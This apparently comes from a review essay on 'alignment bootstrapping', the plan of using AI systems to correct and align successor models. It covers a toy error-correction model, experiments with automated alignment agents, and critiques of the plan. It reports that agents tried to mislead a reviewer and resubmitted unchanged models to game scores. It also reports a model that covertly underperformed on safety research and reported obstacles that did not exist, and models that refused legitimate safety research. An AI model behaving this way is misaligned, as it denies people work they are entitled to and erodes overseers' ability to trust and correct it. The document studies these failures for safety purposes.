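A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let e be the share of cases in which a model behaves badly, and suppose that each round of correction changes it to

e′ = 0.5e + e² + 0.02

The numbers are invented for illustration. The same formula can be written as

e′ = e − (0.5 − e)e + 0.02

so each round removes a fraction 0.5 − e of the existing errors and introduces new ones in 2% of cases. A model with a 10% error rate gets rid of 40% of its errors in a round. At an error rate of 40%, it gets rid of only 10% of them.

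The error rate stays constant when a round removes exactly as many errors as it adds, which means (0.5 − e)e = 0.02. The solutions are

e = (0.5 ± √0.17)/2, or about 0.044 and 0.456

Starting values below 45.6% settle near 4.4%, and those above 45.6% get worse. A starting value of 40% falls to 38% after one round, 24% after five and 8% after ten. A starting value of 50% rises to 52%, then 55%, and reaches 82% after five rounds. Soon after that, the formula gives values above 100% and is no longer valid. The two solutions behave differently because each round multiplies a small distance from a solution by the slope, 0.5 + 2e. The slope is 0.59 at the lower solution, so the distance shrinks, and 1.41 at the upper one, so it grows.

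The threshold comes from the e² term, which assumes that worse models correct a smaller share of their errors. Without it, every round would halve the error rate and add 2 points, and every model would settle at 4% regardless of where it started. The basin narrows as each round adds more new errors. If each round adds 5 points instead of 2, the threshold drops to 36% and the settling point rises to 14%. Above 6.25 points, the basin disappears and every model gets worse. A series of models could therefore start inside the basin and later fall outside it if later generations are harder to train safely and so gain more errors per round.

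Whether correction weakens in this way depends on what does the correcting. A test with a definite answer works equally well on good and bad models. When a model judges its own answers or writes its successor's training data, its flaws affect the result, and the data can pass on traits that no filter catches.

To find where a real system stands relative to the settling point and the threshold, developers would have to measure the curve of e′ against e, which crosses the line e′ = e at both points. They could prepare copies of one model with different error rates, put each through the same round with the copy doing its own judging or writing, and test it before and after on situations that the round did not use. Measurements near the threshold would take a lot of data. For example, detecting a fall from 40% to 38% at two standard errors would take about 4,800 independent answers before the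 round and as many after it.

Deliberately installed flaws may be easier to remove than natural ones. A single error rate can also hide that one flaw has decreased while another has increased. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the kinds of training that reduced reward hacking often increased sycophancy.

Gillen's objection concerns errors that the tests miss. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of cases, the tests detect only half of these, and each round halves the detectable errors without affecting the rest. After five rounds, the measured rate would have fallen from 5% to 0.16%, which would look like convergence on good behaviour, but the true rate would still be above 5%.

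### AI agents that reduce measurable failures

Models can also help correct misalignment by doing alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared their results.

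The agents' score was based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on even one of them scored zero overall. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly reduced performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

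For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods that the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the failure in nearly all of the open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. Agents that optimised for a single benchmark instead of a varied set did not find methods that generalised.

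The agents proposed 1,601 methods, which could not learn from a stronger model, and 74% of them used the target model's own outputs. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. These results are good evidence that self-generated data can correct a flaw when reliable tests guide the choice of method.

The comparison with people is less clear. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

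Another experiment was closer to the situation in Christiano's argument. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 produced a dataset of about 2,400 examples that brought the model's score on automated audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The audits covered only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had optimised for them directly. The two models were also close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index.

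The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts. They mostly resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Monitors caught these attempts, and none became a reported method. The researchers warn that an agent more intent on high scores could tamper with the evaluation more successfully.

### Judging research that has no score

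The agents in these experiments had benchmarks to guide them, but much alignment research has none. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart.

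The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree 77% of the time. Chance is 50%, and with 92 pairs, Fable 5 was about two standard errors above it. The other models scored as low as about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leaders on general benchmarks for agents, so greater general ability did not reliably bring better agreement with experts.

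Some of the errors looked fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more computation for each judgement.

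Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels don't show which research would have succeeded. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on *TASTE* argued that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research proposals with later papers, so it does not rely only on opinions. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on literature available in 2025. They often chose the same topics as papers published in 2026, but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts compared the proposals with those papers without knowing which were which, the proposals fell furthest behind in expected success.

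High scores on general tests do not guarantee good research work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

### Whether models work equally well on safety research

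A model could be good at research and still do less of it when the subject is safety. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an example from OpenAI, whose researchers noticed that the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work.

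The model's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. A simpler explanation is that the model treated the tasks as suspicious and underperformed instead of refusing openly. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation.

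In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four earlier models, although two Claude models often refused to do the research. A model can refuse or quietly underperform without a hidden plan, but both reduce how much it corrects its successor. If safety training makes models wary of anything that resembles misconduct, it could also make them worse at studying misconduct. In the threshold model, this would weaken correction even at a low error rate.

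### Relying on each generation to align the next

Some AI companies plan to have each generation of models do much of the work of aligning a more capable one, a strategy called *alignment bootstrapping*. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives a practical reason for it: models may soon write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to check. Agents also cost less than human researchers, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 in the study of the ten failures. And if the difference in capability between generations stays small, each needs to solve only slightly harder problems than the last.

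*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could fail even if no model deliberately sabotages it. At each step, people and models have to estimate how likely the next model is to be safe. Developers can't test this by releasing the model in dangerous situations, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. There is no clear standard for judging how much that evidence proves, and people make systematic errors when they judge it.

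Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they miss the flaw whenever that assumption is false, the chance is 10%. Models that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions.

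Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same problems but expect them to be worse in automated research. Training for human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Models also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and they produce more work than people can review carefully. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors, but here developers might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

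Christiano's argument is a partial answer, because a corrigible model would help find earlier generations' mistakes. If each of ten handovers has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the whole series has only about a 60% chance of being sound unless later generations can repair earlier mistakes. But a model must recognise a mistake to repair it, and its training may have favoured the same mistake.

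Other critics object that the plan as a whole stakes a potentially catastrophic outcome on an untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty. Its defenders can answer that a company that refuses to use it may lose the lead to one with worse methods. That answer justifies bootstrapping only if the companies cannot agree to slow down. In the one good ending Gillen sees for the plan, the engineers or their AI agents realise they cannot find the remaining flaws and press for a pause while researchers develop systems that people can understand.

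Chen and colleagues suggest a more limited use in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and people refine the results. This approach works well for failures that people already know how to measure. It helps less with rare or new failures. It also helps less with failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each test would take so long that alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

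Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to measure the risk of undetected mistakes. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would use other agents to help find them. The share they missed would give developers a first estimate of how many errors might survive a handover, although the agent would hide only the kinds of error it could recognise.
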